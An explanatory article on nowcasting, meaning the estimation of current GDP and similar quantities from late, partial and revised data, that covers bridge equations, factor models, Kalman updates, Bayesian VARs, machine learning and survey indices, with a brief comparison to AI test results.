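# Nowcasting: estimating the present state of a system from late, partial and revised data

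## What nowcasting is and why the present has to be estimated

Nowcasting means estimating a quantity's current or very recent value before its definitive measurement is available. Weather services, central banks and public health agencies do it because they have to act on conditions that nobody has fully measured yet. Researchers who follow artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem. They want to know what the most capable systems can do today, but the available test results are few, late and open to correction.

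The standard example is gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. A central bank setting interest rates in late November wants to know how the economy is doing at that time. But the newest official GDP figure covers July to September, and the statisticians who compiled it will probably revise it.

### Origin of the term

"Nowcasting" is a contraction of "now" and "forecasting", and meteorologists used it first. *Nowcasting Guidelines* (Schmid, Wang and Harou, 2019) traces the definition to Keith Browning, who in 1981 described nowcasting as a detailed account of the current weather plus a prediction of how it would change within a few hours. Meteorologists do not fully agree on how many hours. A working group of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) settled on six in 2010, while WMO's *Definitions of Meteorological Forecasting Ranges*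 gives two.

Nowcasters at weather services with good radar start from dense, recent observations. Radar observes rain and hail in three dimensions every few minutes, and within about 60 kilometres it detects detail smaller than a kilometre. One common technique measures how the rain has moved between the latest images and projects that motion forward. Schmid and colleagues explain that forecasters accept such simple methods because full physical models of the atmosphere take too long to run.

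Economists have no equivalent of radar for observing a country's output directly, so most of their work in nowcasting goes into estimating the present. *Where Are We Now?* (Evans, 2005) presents a model that estimates American GDP daily from scheduled statistical announcements, allowing for the different delay of each one. Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008) then showed how to use a large set of monthly indicators at once. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013), a survey of the field, credits these two works with giving economic nowcasting its formal statistical framework. The Federal Reserve Board had started a project on the Giannone, Reichlin and Small model in 2003, and the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund later built their own versions.

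### How late GDP figures are, and how much they change

Every economic figure has a reference period, the stretch of time it describes, and a later publication date. For GDP, the reference period is usually a quarter. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) published its first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 on 29 October, 29 days after the quarter ended and almost four months after it began. That estimate put growth at an annual rate of 3.4%. Four weeks later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised it to 4.3%. A third estimate is due on 23 December, when the following quarter will be nearly over.

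Euro-area figures used to come out two to three weeks later than American ones, according to Bańbura and colleagues (2013), but that gap has closed. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, introduced a faster "preliminary flash" estimate in April 2016, according to CME Group. It now publishes this estimate about 30 days after the quarter ends, with further estimates at about 45, 65 and 110 days. The figure for the third quarter of 2026 came out on 30 October, one day after the American one. National offices have sped up too. In *Designing a Nowcasting Model for GDP Growth*, van Rooijen, van Dijk and de Winter (2025) note that the Dutch office cut its delay from 45 to 30 days at the start of 2025.

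The faster figure is based on less information. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.4% in the euro area* (2026) used data from 19 of the EU's 27 member states. Those 19 cover 96% of euro-area GDP, but Eurostat warns that the underlying sources are also incomplete.

Delays can also lengthen with little warning. After the federal government shutdown of autumn 2025, BEA cancelled its first estimate for the third quarter of that year. BEA's *Economic Release Schedule Updates* (2025) scheduled the first figure for 23 December, 84 days after the quarter's end. BEA (2026) also moved the next quarter's first estimate from 29 January to 20 February and postponed the second because the source data would not be ready.

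Revisions are routine. For the first quarter of 2026, *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) lists successive BEA estimates of American growth of 2.0%, 1.6% and 2.1%. On 30 September BEA raised the figure again, to 2.5%. Its estimate for the second quarter was 1.5% in July and August, then rose to 2.2%. Anyone who judged the spring economy by the August figure would have put growth about a third below BEA's estimate five weeks later.

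European revisions look smaller than American ones, partly because of the units. Eurostat's figures here are changes from one quarter to the next, whereas BEA states what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.3% in both the euro area and the EU* (2026) gave the first figure for the last quarter of 2025, and its *GDP up by 0.1% in both the euro area and the EU* (2026) gave the first figure for the following quarter. By October the euro-area figures were 0.2% and 0.0%. WAM's *EU* (2026), a news agency report of Eurostat's 13 November release, gives American growth in the third quarter as 0.8% on the European basis, which matches BEA's original 3.4%. BEA's upward revision of 0.9 points in November is therefore roughly 0.2 points on that basis. The same report shows euro-area growth for that quarter unchanged at 0.4%.

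### Missing, incomplete and provisional figures

Current data can be defective in three ways, and each calls for its own remedy.

A figure is missing when nobody has published one for the reference period. It can be inferred from published series that tend to move with it. On 25 November 2026, for example, the United States had no official figure for fourth-quarter GDP, but GDPNow, a model run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, produced a nowcast of 2.9% growth, as the economist Menzie Chinn reported on his blog (Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*).

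A figure is incomplete when it is available but some of the data it should cover has not arrived. Eurostat's 30-day estimate is slightly incomplete. Disease counts are far more so, because today's count of the people who fell ill yesterday includes only those whose reports have already come in. To correct for this, nowcasters use past delays to estimate what share of reports usually arrives by this stage, then scale the count up accordingly.

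A figure is provisional when its compilers expect to replace it with a better one, even if its coverage is complete. The remedy is to study how large past revisions tend to be and whether they lean in one direction. This helps more when revisions correct measurement errors than when they bring in new information, because only errors leave a pattern that someone could have spotted in advance. Before the November 2026 revision to American third-quarter growth, a Reuters poll of economists had pointed to 3.5%, as The Standard reported in *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). The economists therefore expected an upward revision of 0.1 percentage points, but the actual revision was 0.9 points.

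Confusing these defects leads to mistakes. A provisional growth rate can be revised up or down, but a count of cases nearly always rises as late reports come in. An analyst who treats an incomplete count as merely provisional will conclude that an epidemic is fading when the reports are late. A number can also have more than one defect, as with Eurostat's first estimate, which is both incomplete and provisional.

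Standard nowcasting models handle missing figures much better than provisional ones. When Bańbura and colleagues derive how a new release should change a nowcast, they ignore revisions to older data to keep the derivation simple. Van Rooijen and colleagues do the same twelve years later. This is reasonable for working out what a new release adds, but revisions then have to be handled separately.

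### Vintages and the ragged edge

A vintage is a data set as it stood on a given date, before later additions and revisions. The table shows a small vintage for 1 October 2026, the day after the third quarter ended. Two of the series are official US statistics, with release dates from BEA's *Release Schedule*. The third is a generic business survey, in which firms answer questions about their orders and output. Its results usually appear around the end of the month they describe.

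| Monthly series, as seen on 1 October 2026 | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business survey (typical timing) | filled | filled | filled |
| Personal income and outlays | filled | provisional | empty |
| International trade in goods and services | provisional | empty | empty |

"Provisional" marks the newest official figure in a series, which the next release may change. "Filled" marks either an official figure that has already been through a later release or a survey result, which compilers seldom revise. An annual revision can still change official figures marked "filled".

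The uneven right-hand side of the table is called the ragged edge, and it arises because agencies publish their series with different delays. BEA had released August's income and spending figures on 30 September, but August's trade figures were not due until 6 October. Bańbura and colleagues write Ωᵥ for all the data in vintage v, and Tₙ(v) for the last period for which series n has a figure in that vintage. In the table, T is September for the survey, August for income and July for trade. The edge is ragged whenever T differs between series. The nowcast is the expected value of the target (the quantity being estimated) given Ωᵥ.

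Nowcasting models are designed to keep the figures that an analyst would lose by cutting every series back to July, the last month that all three cover. That cut would avoid the problem, but it would discard three of the six published figures, including everything known about August and September.

A week later, the table would include the August trade figure, and the July figure might have changed. If it had, the new vintage would differ from the old one by more than an extra cell, so anyone who later wants to know how well a nowcast could have done on 1 October needs the table as it stood that day.

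### What the nowcast is aiming at

Since official figures are revised, a nowcast needs a precise target. "American growth in the third quarter" is too vague, because BEA has already published two estimates of it and will publish more. On 26 August 2026 GDPNow put growth for that quarter at 4.6%, according to the Atlanta Fed text reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Latest Third-Quarter GDP Growth Estimate 4.6 Percent* (2026). That was 1.2 points above BEA's October figure and 0.3 points above its November figure. The Atlanta Fed describes GDPNow as a nowcast of the official estimate before its release, which suggests judging it against the October figure. A reader more interested in the economy than in the next announcement might prefer a later one. One quarter can't show how accurate the model is, and the August number was an early reading that the bank later updated.

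Revisions to past data also affect estimates of the present. Chinn charted the level of fourth-quarter GDP by applying the nowcast growth rate to BEA's revised third-quarter level. The November revision therefore raised his estimate of current output by about 0.2%, regardless of what happened to the growth rate in October and November.

Even the latest official GDP figure is an estimate, because nobody can observe GDP directly. BEA also publishes gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up what households, firms and government earn from production. In principle GDI and GDP are equal, since every sale is somebody's income, so when their growth rates differ, at least one must be wrong and both may be. BEA's third estimate for the first quarter of 2026 had GDP growing at 2.1% and GDI at 1.2%, with an average of 1.7%.

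Statisticians deal with this by assuming a latent state, an unobserved quantity that several series measure imperfectly. In the models that Bańbura and colleagues survey, the latent state is usually the overall condition of the economy, and income, trade and survey answers each reflect it with some error. If one series has no figure for September, the others still carry information about the state that month, and an algorithm called the Kalman filter uses them to estimate the missing figure.

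### How nowcasting differs from forecasting

A nowcast concerns a period that is under way or just over and is based partly on evidence from that period, unlike a forecast, which concerns a period that has not begun. On 1 October 2026, for example, a survey of firms in September was direct evidence about the third quarter, but no such evidence existed for the first quarter of 2027. Some economists use "backcast" for a quarter that has ended but has no official figure, while Bańbura and colleagues count the very recent past as part of nowcasting.

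The work is also more continuous, because a nowcaster keeps re-estimating the same quarter as new data come in and has to explain why the estimate changed.

The distinction matters because, as Bańbura and colleagues conclude, the ability to forecast GDP growth is mostly an ability to estimate the current quarter and the one before it. They compare forecasts with a constant-growth rule, which predicts the same growth rate whatever the latest data show. They report that statistical models and institutions' own forecasts beat the rule substantially only at very short horizons, above all for the current quarter. Accuracy also improves as data accumulate during the quarter, as one would expect if the gains come from evidence about the period itself.

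This finding is about GDP growth, which tends to return towards its average after a good or bad quarter. That makes it hard, further ahead, to beat a rule that predicts the same growth rate every quarter. A quantity with a steadier trend might be predictable much further ahead.

The survey also found that automatic models do as well as institutions that add their own judgement. In more recent Dutch research, Van Rooijen and colleagues tested models on data from 2013 to 2023. Their preferred model beat professional forecasters in normal conditions, but the professionals did far better than the statistical models during the COVID crisis. The models had been estimated on ordinary quarters, which held little information about an economic shutdown, whereas the forecasters could also use the news.

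### The same defects in AI test results

AI test results can be missing, incomplete and provisional too. Nobody runs every test on every system, so many scores do not exist. Developers and evaluators publish some results months after the test, so the record of recent months is incomplete. Test designers also correct faulty questions, which changes scores that looked settled. Some researchers already borrow the idea of a latent state. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score per system, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

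A GDP nowcaster normally finds out within weeks how far off the estimate was, because the official figure comes out on a scheduled date, but no statistical office issues a figure for what AI systems can do. This raises the question of whether remedies developed for GDP and disease counts still work on AI test results.

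## Combining incomplete indicators into one estimate

Inferring a missing GDP figure from related indicators takes some work because most of them are monthly while GDP is quarterly, they are published with different delays, and there may be dozens of them. Economists use methods ranging from a single equation that fits in a spreadsheet to models that describe every indicator at once.

### Bridge equations

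The simplest tool is the bridge equation, a regression (a line fitted to past data) that links quarterly GDP growth to one monthly indicator:

GDP growth = α + β × (quarterly growth of the indicator) + error

The nowcaster estimates α and β from past quarters, for which both figures exist. In the current quarter, the indicator is usually missing a month or two of data, so the nowcaster forecasts those months from the indicator's past values and then calculates its growth for the quarter.

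Suppose an index of industrial production averaged 100.0 in the second quarter and stood at 100.4 in July and 100.8 in August. The September figure is not out yet, but is forecast to be 100.9 based on past production figures. The third-quarter average is then 100.7, which is 0.7% higher than in the second quarter. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.4, the nowcast for GDP growth is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.48%.

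A nowcaster with several indicators can run one equation for each and average the results. They can also nowcast each component of GDP, such as consumption or exports, and add them up. The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow uses bridge equations in this way, according to *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). This method lets readers see how much each component adds to growth.

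The September forecast is the weak point because it depends only on earlier production figures. If a September business survey showed a collapse in orders, the production forecast would still be 100.9. A second bridge equation could use the survey, but averaging the two equations does not show how far the survey should change the production forecast. Bańbura and colleagues call bridge equations "partial" models because they do not describe how the indicators and GDP move together.

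### MIDAS regression

A MIDAS (mixed-data sampling) regression puts the monthly figures directly into the quarterly equation and estimates how much weight each month gets. It doesn't require a separate forecast of the missing months.

With a separate coefficient for every past month, there would soon be too many to estimate reliably from the available data. One common version therefore sets all the weights with two numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, making the weight on the m-th most recent month proportional to exp(θ₁m + θ₂m²). With θ₁ = −0.5, θ₂ = 0 and three months of data, the weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, starting from the newest month.

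MIDAS deals with the ragged edge by shifting each series forward so that its latest figure lines up with the target quarter. On 1 October the latest production figure might be August's, and two weeks later it would be September's. The coefficients therefore mean different things on the two dates, and the nowcaster has to estimate a new equation for each stage of the quarter. A MIDAS equation can also include only a handful of indicators. And because it predicts only GDP, it gives no expected value for the next production figure, so nowcasters can't use it to judge whether that figure was surprisingly good or bad.

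### The dynamic factor model

A dynamic factor model uses two equations to describe all the indicators jointly. Most economic series rise and fall together, and the model attributes this shared movement to one or a few unobserved factors, which are the latent state introduced earlier.

The measurement equation links each series to the factor:

xᵢₜ = λᵢfₜ + eᵢₜ

Here xᵢₜ is the value of series i in month t, rescaled so that every series has an average of zero and the same variability. The factor is fₜ, and the loading λᵢ measures how strongly the series responds to it. The term eᵢₜ covers whatever is specific to the series. A strike at a large car plant, for example, would lower industrial production through eᵢₜ without implying that the whole economy had weakened.

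The transition equation describes how the factor changes from month to month:

fₜ = afₜ₋₁ + uₜ

If a is 0.7 and the factor was 1.0 in August, the model's starting estimate for September, before any September data arrive, is 0.7. The term uₜ stands for new shocks. Models with several factors have the same form, with a list of factors in place of fₜ and a table of coefficients in place of a. A measurement equation and a transition equation together make a state-space model.

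This structure reduces the number of coefficients to estimate. If each of 24 series depended on last month's value of all 24, the nowcaster would have to estimate 576 coefficients. A model with one factor needs 24 loadings and one value of a, plus the sizes of the errors. The reduction matters because economists have only a few decades of monthly data.

Standard factor models simplify by assuming that the parts of different series that the common factors don't explain are unrelated. This cannot be quite true of two measures of employment, for example. Bańbura and colleagues point to mathematical results and simulations in which the factors are still estimated well despite such errors, even with only a handful of series. Van Rooijen and colleagues relax a different assumption by letting the unexplained part of each series depend on its own value in the previous month, because most economic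 series are persistent.

### Linking monthly and quarterly growth

GDP is quarterly, so a monthly model needs a rule that connects the two. Third-quarter growth compares output in July to September with output in April to June. In logarithms, and up to a division by three, the comparison is approximately the sum of three differences: September minus June, August minus May, and July minus April. Each difference is the sum of three monthly growth rates:

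- September minus June is the growth of July, August and September.
- August minus May is the growth of June, July and August.
- July minus April is the growth of May, June and July.

Counting how often each month appears gives the rule:

third-quarter growth ≈ ⅓ × (September + 2 × August + 3 × July + 2 × June + May)

Bańbura and colleagues use the weights 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 without dividing them by three, which changes only the scale of the unobserved monthly series.

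The weights depend on how many months of each quarter a change affects. If output jumps by 0.9% in July and then stays flat, all three months of the third quarter are higher, so third-quarter growth is 0.9%. The same jump in September raises only one of the three months, so growth is 0.3%. A jump in May also gives 0.3%, because it raises all three months of the third quarter but also two of the three months of the second quarter.

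May, June and July carry six of the nine units of weight in third-quarter growth, so two-thirds of the weight belongs to months that are over by the end of July. Data about May and June are therefore still useful for nowcasting the third quarter.

### Why the ragged edge becomes a missing-data problem

In a monthly model, GDP is a series with a figure every third month and blanks in between. An unpublished September trade figure is also a blank, and so are the years before a recent series began. The nowcaster can treat all three kinds of blank the same way.

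The Kalman filter does this by working through the months in order. For each month, it first applies the transition equation to get a starting estimate of the factor, which is more uncertain than the previous month's estimate. It then corrects the starting estimate using the difference between each published figure and the value the model predicted. It makes no correction for blank cells.

For the three-series vintage of 1 October shown earlier, the filter would make three corrections for July, two for August and one for September. The nowcaster doesn't have to build a separate forecasting model for each series. A second pass, the Kalman smoother, runs backwards through the data and uses later figures to improve the estimates for earlier months. The measurement equation then converts the monthly factor estimates into estimates of the missing figures, including GDP.

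### Estimating the coefficients

The filter needs values for the loadings, the error variances and a. Either these parameters or the factor would be easy to estimate if the other were known, but neither is. There are two common ways to estimate both.

Giannone, Reichlin and Small used a two-step procedure. They first took the months with no missing data and calculated principal components, which are weighted averages of the series that capture as much of the shared movement as possible. Treating these as the factors, they estimated the coefficients by ordinary regression. In the second step they kept those coefficients and ran the Kalman smoother on the full data set, including the ragged edge. A bridge equation then linked GDP to the resulting factors. Figures from the incomplete recent months therefore affect the nowcast but not the coefficients.

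The alternative is maximum likelihood estimation, which means finding the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. Nowcasters usually do this with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from principal components. In each round, it estimates the factors and their uncertainty from the current coefficients, then recalculates the coefficients from those estimates. Van Rooijen and colleagues stop when a round changes the log-likelihood by less than about 0.001%, or after 500 rounds.

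EM needs more computation than the two-step method, but it can use series with gaps anywhere and makes better use of small data sets. It also lets the nowcaster build the 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 rule into the loadings. Bańbura and colleagues regarded EM as the state of the art in 2013, and the Dutch central bank's economists still chose it in 2025.

### A Kalman update by hand

A model with one unknown number can show how the filter weights evidence. Suppose that before any data for this quarter arrive, the estimate of the quarter's growth is 2.0%, with a variance (expected squared error) of 1.0.

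A business survey then implies growth of 1.0%, with an error variance of 1.0. The release surprise is the difference between the new figure and the model's prediction of it, here 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. The weight on the surprise is

weight = variance of the estimate ÷ (variance of the estimate + error variance of the release)

which comes to 1.0 ÷ (1.0 + 1.0) = 0.5. The nowcast therefore changes by 0.5 × −1.0 and falls to 1.5%. Its variance shrinks by the same proportion, from 1.0 to 0.5.

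Production data then imply growth of 2.5%, with an error variance of 0.25. The surprise is now measured from 1.5%, so it is +1.0.

| Release | Nowcast before | Release implies | Surprise | Weight | Change | Nowcast after | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business survey | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Production | 1.50 | 2.50 | +1.00 | 0.67 | +0.67 | 2.17 | 0.17 |

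The two surprises are the same size, but the production figures have the larger effect because they are more precise. If they had implied exactly 1.5%, the nowcast would have stayed at 1.5%, though its variance would still have fallen to 0.17.

The order of the releases changes how much each one seems to matter. If production came out first, it would raise the nowcast from 2.0% to 2.4%. The survey would then lower it by 0.23 points to the same final 2.17%, less than half the effect it had when it came first. An imprecise indicator can therefore be valuable simply because it is early, which is one reason nowcasters use surveys.

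The calculation assumes that the survey and the production data have unrelated errors. If the same distortion affected both, the second release would add less than the table shows and the variance of 0.17 would be too small.

### Explaining why a nowcast changed

With many series, the same logic gives a general formula. Bańbura and colleagues compare the nowcasts from two successive vintages, Ωᵥ and Ωᵥ₊₁:

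new nowcast − old nowcast = Σⱼ δⱼ × (xⱼ − E[xⱼ | Ωᵥ])

The term in brackets is the release surprise for series j: the published figure minus the value the model predicted from the old vintage. They call it "news", but economists also use that word for a type of revision, so "release surprise" is clearer. The weight δⱼ depends on how closely the surprise is related to the target and how much it overlaps with the other surprises. Written for all the releases together, the weights are

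δ = Cov(target, surprises) × Var(surprises)⁻¹

With a single release, this reduces to the ratio used above. If the survey and the production data had come out on the same day, both surprises would be measured from 2.0%, giving −1.0 and +0.5. With weights of 1/6 and 4/6, they would raise the nowcast by 0.17 to the same 2.17%.

The Bank of Finland's *New tools for monitoring the economy* gives an example of how new data change a nowcast. The bank's model had predicted an unemployment rate of 8.3% for October 2017, and the published rate was 8.1%. It had also predicted that job vacancies would rise 0.6%, and they rose 0.5%. The lower-than-predicted unemployment rate added 0.2 points to the nowcast for fourth-quarter GDP growth and the smaller rise in vacancies subtracted 0.1, so the nowcast went from 1.2% to 1.3%.

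Bańbura and colleagues used the formula to replay the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Their model had 24 series, some of them daily, and they updated it every day from 1 October. The largest revision came in mid-October, when September's industrial production figures sharply lowered the nowcast, and most later releases lowered it further. The variance of the nowcast fell from 0.066 to 0.015 before the first GDP estimate came out, with the largest reductions coming from the monthly employment reports. Stock prices and other daily financial series contributed only 8% of the reduction. The surprises in these daily series were often large, but they raised the nowcast one day and lowered it the next. The researchers used coefficients estimated on data up to 2010, so the replay shows how releases change the model's nowcast but is not a fair test of its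 accuracy in 2008.

The formula doesn't cover revisions to older data or changes in the coefficients, so van Rooijen and colleagues put their effects in a separate category when explaining their nowcasts. In their example, the second quarter of 2025, stock market turbulence and weak April figures for output and income pushed their estimate of Dutch growth below zero, and May's data partly reversed the fall. By 15 July the estimate was 0.08%, compared with an official figure of 0.2%.

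### How many series and factors to use

The evidence suggests that a couple of dozen well-chosen series are enough for a nowcasting model. Bańbura and colleagues use only the headline figure from each official report. Some of the same economists had found in earlier research that adding industry-level detail barely improved or reduced accuracy.

Van Rooijen and colleagues tested this more systematically by building 360 versions of a factor model for Dutch GDP and using each to estimate growth in the 41 quarters from mid-2013 to mid-2023. They re-estimated each version every month on the previous ten years of data, then ran a regression on the size of the errors to isolate the effect of each design choice. Data sets of 24, 67 and 129 monthly series did about equally well. The largest gave squared errors about 3% higher than the smallest, a difference the researchers consider too small to matter.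 They chose the 67-series set over the smallest because the extra series can help explain the nowcast to policymakers, who want to know what particular releases imply.

The number of factors mattered more. Three factors worked best, improving accuracy by up to 17% for quarters that had just ended. Most of the gain came after COVID began. Before then, only the third factor helped noticeably, and only for quarters that had just ended. Bańbura and colleagues had used a single factor for the United States and found that adding a second made little difference. One factor may be enough in normal times, but series that usually move together can diverge in an unusual crisis.

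Correcting extreme values involves a similar trade-off. When the researchers excluded the COVID quarters, leaving extreme values uncorrected made forecasts for the next quarter up to 37% less accurate. But they attribute part of their model's failure in 2020 to the correction, because it trimmed the figures that showed how severe the downturn was.

Economists disagree about whether daily financial data improve nowcasts. Bańbura and colleagues found that adding daily and weekly series did not significantly improve theirs. They estimate that stock prices share around 30% of their variation with the wider economy over a typical eight-year business cycle, but less than 2% over cycles shorter than a year. A 2013 study by Andreou, Ghysels and Kourtellos found that financial data improved GDP nowcasts considerably. It used many more financial series, but it also treated monthly surveys and employment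 reports as if they were quarterly. This removed their main advantage, early release, and so may have made the financial data look more useful than they are.

### How much factor models improve on simpler methods

Bańbura and colleagues tested their model on American data from 1995 to 2010, mostly using the figures available on each date. The model was more accurate than the average of 23 bridge equations, one for each indicator, and about as accurate as a mid-quarter survey of professional forecasters.

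In the Dutch results, the factor model's advantage was larger late in the quarter than early. In the third month, a model that predicted growth only from the previous quarter's growth had errors 19% larger than the factor model's. In the first month its errors were 4% larger, and for forecasts of the next quarter there was no gap.

Outside the three worst COVID quarters, the model also beat professional forecasters only late in the quarter. Their errors were 43% larger than the model's in the third month but slightly smaller in the first two. Timing may explain part of the third-month gap, because the survey firm collects their forecasts only once a quarter, while the researchers updated the model every month.

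### Large Bayesian vector autoregressions

The main alternative for describing many series jointly is the vector autoregression (VAR), which has no factors and instead lets every series depend on the past values of all the others. This makes it flexible, but it needs many coefficients. *Nowcasting with large Bayesian vector autoregressions* (Cimadomo, Giannone and colleagues, 2020) uses 18 American series and, in one version, 17 months of past values. That version has more than 5,500 coefficients, far too many for ordinary regression.

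The Bayesian solution is to start from a simple assumption, usually that each series will stay where it was last month apart from random changes, and depart from it only as far as the data justify. A number called λ (unrelated to the factor loadings) controls how far the estimates can move from this assumption. If λ is zero, the data have no influence, and as λ grows, the results approach those of ordinary regression. The model also pulls coefficients on older months more strongly toward zero. Cimadomo and colleagues estimate λ together with the model's other parameters, so their margins of error include the uncertainty about λ.

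They tried three ways of combining monthly and quarterly data:

- treating quarterly series as monthly ones with blanks, as in a factor model;
- splitting each monthly series into three quarterly ones, for the first, second and third months of the quarter;
- estimating a quarterly model and converting it into a monthly one.

In principle a VAR has some advantages over a factor model. Most factor models assume that a shock reaches every series at the same time, whereas a VAR allows some to react before others. A VAR can also use the levels of series, while factor models generally need growth rates or other changes.

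These advantages did not make the nowcasts more accurate. Cimadomo and colleagues tested all three versions on each week from 2005 to early 2018, using the data available at the time, and found them about as accurate as the factor model of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The choice of method may therefore depend on what else an institution needs. Many central banks already use VARs to study scenarios, such as how a fall in output would affect inflation, and can use the same tool for nowcasting.

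Researchers at the Bank of Finland built a large Bayesian VAR. The bank's *The Nowcasting model* describes a working model with nearly 50 variables that the bank updates when new statistics come out. In *Nowcasting in real time*, Juvonen and Lindblad (2025) evaluated nowcasts that users of a large Bayesian VAR had produced and stored as the data arrived. These nowcasts were about as accurate as the statistical office's first GDP estimates. This is unusually good evidence because nobody could adjust the model after seeing the results.

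### Where machine learning has helped

Machine learning methods can pick up relationships that a factor model misses. For example, a fall in orders might matter only once it passes a certain size. *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (Kant, Pick and de Winter, 2024) compared several of these methods with a factor model, using 83 monthly series to estimate Dutch GDP growth in the 108 quarters from 1992 to 2018. LASSO is a regression that sets the coefficients of most series to zero. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees (400 here), each of which groups past quarters by whether indicators were above or below certain values. The MIDAS model in this test used factors extracted from the monthly data.

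The table shows each method's typical error divided by that of the constant-growth rule, which here predicts average past growth. A ratio below 1 means the method had a smaller error than the rule. The last column gives the ratio for the simple average of the different methods' nowcasts.

| When the estimate was made | Factor model | MIDAS | LASSO | Random forest | Average of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
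| Month 1 of the quarter | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Month 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Month 3 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| One month after the quarter | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Two months after | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The random forest was the most accurate method early in the quarter, when little data was available. In the first month, its error was only about 0.05 percentage points of quarterly growth lower than the factor model's. As more data came in, the factor model's error fell by about a fifth, while the random forest's barely fell. The factor model had caught up by the third month and was the most accurate method after the quarter ended.

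These averages combine very different results for recessions and expansions. In the third month of the quarter, the factor model's error was 25% below the rule's in recessions but 7% above it in the 57 quarters of expansion. The random forest's error was 15% below the rule's in recessions and 2% above it in expansions. During expansions, then, neither method did better than assuming average growth. Most of the benefit came from 22 recession quarters, a small sample for deciding which method is best. The researchers also used revised data throughout, which they expect to have little effect on the ranking, though it may make all the models look better.

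Results for the United States are also mixed. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas as showing that machine learning versions of MIDAS beat factor models on the same data. According to Kant and colleagues, however, the only form of penalised regression in that study that beat the New York Fed's factor model was the version of LASSO that Babii and co-authors proposed.

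*Explainable Machine Learning for Macroeconomic and Financial Nowcasting* (2025) recommends factor models when the series share a strong, stable common movement and the ragged edge is the main difficulty. It recommends machine learning when thresholds matter or relationships keep changing. The advice is sensible but hard to follow in real time, since a nowcaster seldom knows that a relationship is about to change.

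*Nowcasting US GDP Using Tree-Based Ensemble Models and Dynamic Factors* (Soybilgen and Yazgan, 2021) combines the two approaches. It uses a factor model to fill the ragged edge and condense ten groups of indicators into factors, then feeds the factors into random forests and similar methods.

Averaging the nowcasts of different models is simpler still. In the Dutch test, the equal-weighted average was close to the most accurate at every stage in the table, though never the best. Kant and colleagues also tried setting each model's weight with a regression on past results. This did worse than the constant-growth rule in the first two months of the quarter, with a ratio of 1.05, and beat the equal-weighted average only in the last estimate, two months after the quarter had ended.

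## Using surveys and other fast proxies

Nowcasters rely on surveys because firms can describe the current month before anyone has added up what they produced. Economists call these answers "soft" data and measured quantities, such as industrial production, "hard" data. Surveys are proxies, as are internet searches and people's estimates of their own productivity, because they stand in for a quantity that has no figure yet. Proxies depend on a stable relationship with the quantity they stand in for, and that relationship can weaken without any obvious sign in the figures.

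### Turning survey answers into an index

A typical business survey asks each firm whether its output rose, fell or stayed the same last month. Survey compilers often turn the answers into a diffusion index:

index = percentage reporting a rise + ½ × percentage reporting no change

Suppose 200 firms answer: 60 report a rise, 100 report no change and 40 report a fall. The shares are 30%, 50% and 20%, so the index is 30 + 25 = 55. Because the shares always add up to 100, an equivalent formula is

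index = 50 + ½ × (percentage reporting a rise − percentage reporting a fall)

A reading of 50 therefore means rises and falls are equally common. Statisticians call the difference in brackets the balance, which is 10 in the example. Many European surveys publish the balance instead of the index.

The index measures how widespread growth is, not how large it is. It would be 55 whether the 60 growing firms had expanded by 1% or by 10%. If every firm reported a fall, it would be zero in both a mild downturn and a collapse. A drop from 58 to 55 means that growth became less widespread, not that output fell. A nowcaster can link the index to GDP growth with a bridge equation.

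The best-known index of this type is the purchasing managers' index (PMI). The euro-area manufacturing PMI is based on a survey of about 3,000 purchasing managers that covers production, orders, employment, prices, deliveries and inventories.

### Why an early indicator can outweigh a better one

Basselier, de Antonio Liedo and Langenus (2017), in *Nowcasting real economic activity in the euro area*, measured how much each data release typically changes a GDP nowcast. They multiplied each release's weight in the model by the typical size of its surprise and called the result the standard impact.

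The table applies this measure to the survey and production figures from the earlier Kalman example. If the survey comes first, its surprise has a variance of 2.0 (1.0 from the nowcast and 1.0 from the survey's own error), so the typical surprise is √2, or 1.41. Multiplying this by the survey's weight of 0.5 gives a standard impact of 0.71 percentage points.

| Order of release | Standard impact of survey | Standard impact of production |
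|---|---|---|
| Survey first | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Production first | 0.18 | 0.89 |

The survey has the larger impact when it comes first, although its error variance is four times that of the production figure.

Basselier and colleagues applied the idea to 34 data series covering 15 years, using each figure as first published. They calculated the impacts with a four-factor model updated twice a month. The euro-area manufacturing PMI had the largest total impact over a half-year of releases, followed by three other business surveys, two of them German. Euro-area industrial production came fifth and was the only hard indicator in the top ten.

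In an earlier draft, Basselier and colleagues list the PMI as appearing about three weeks into the month it describes, and euro-area industrial production about 45 days after the month ends. July's PMI typically moved the nowcast for third-quarter growth by about 0.06 percentage points, and July's industrial production moved it by 0.07. The PMI ranked higher overall because the ranking also counts effects on the nowcast for the following quarter, which hard data barely changed. Belgium's first GDP estimate came out two weeks before the euro-area figure but had very little impact, because earlier releases had already supplied most of the information in it.

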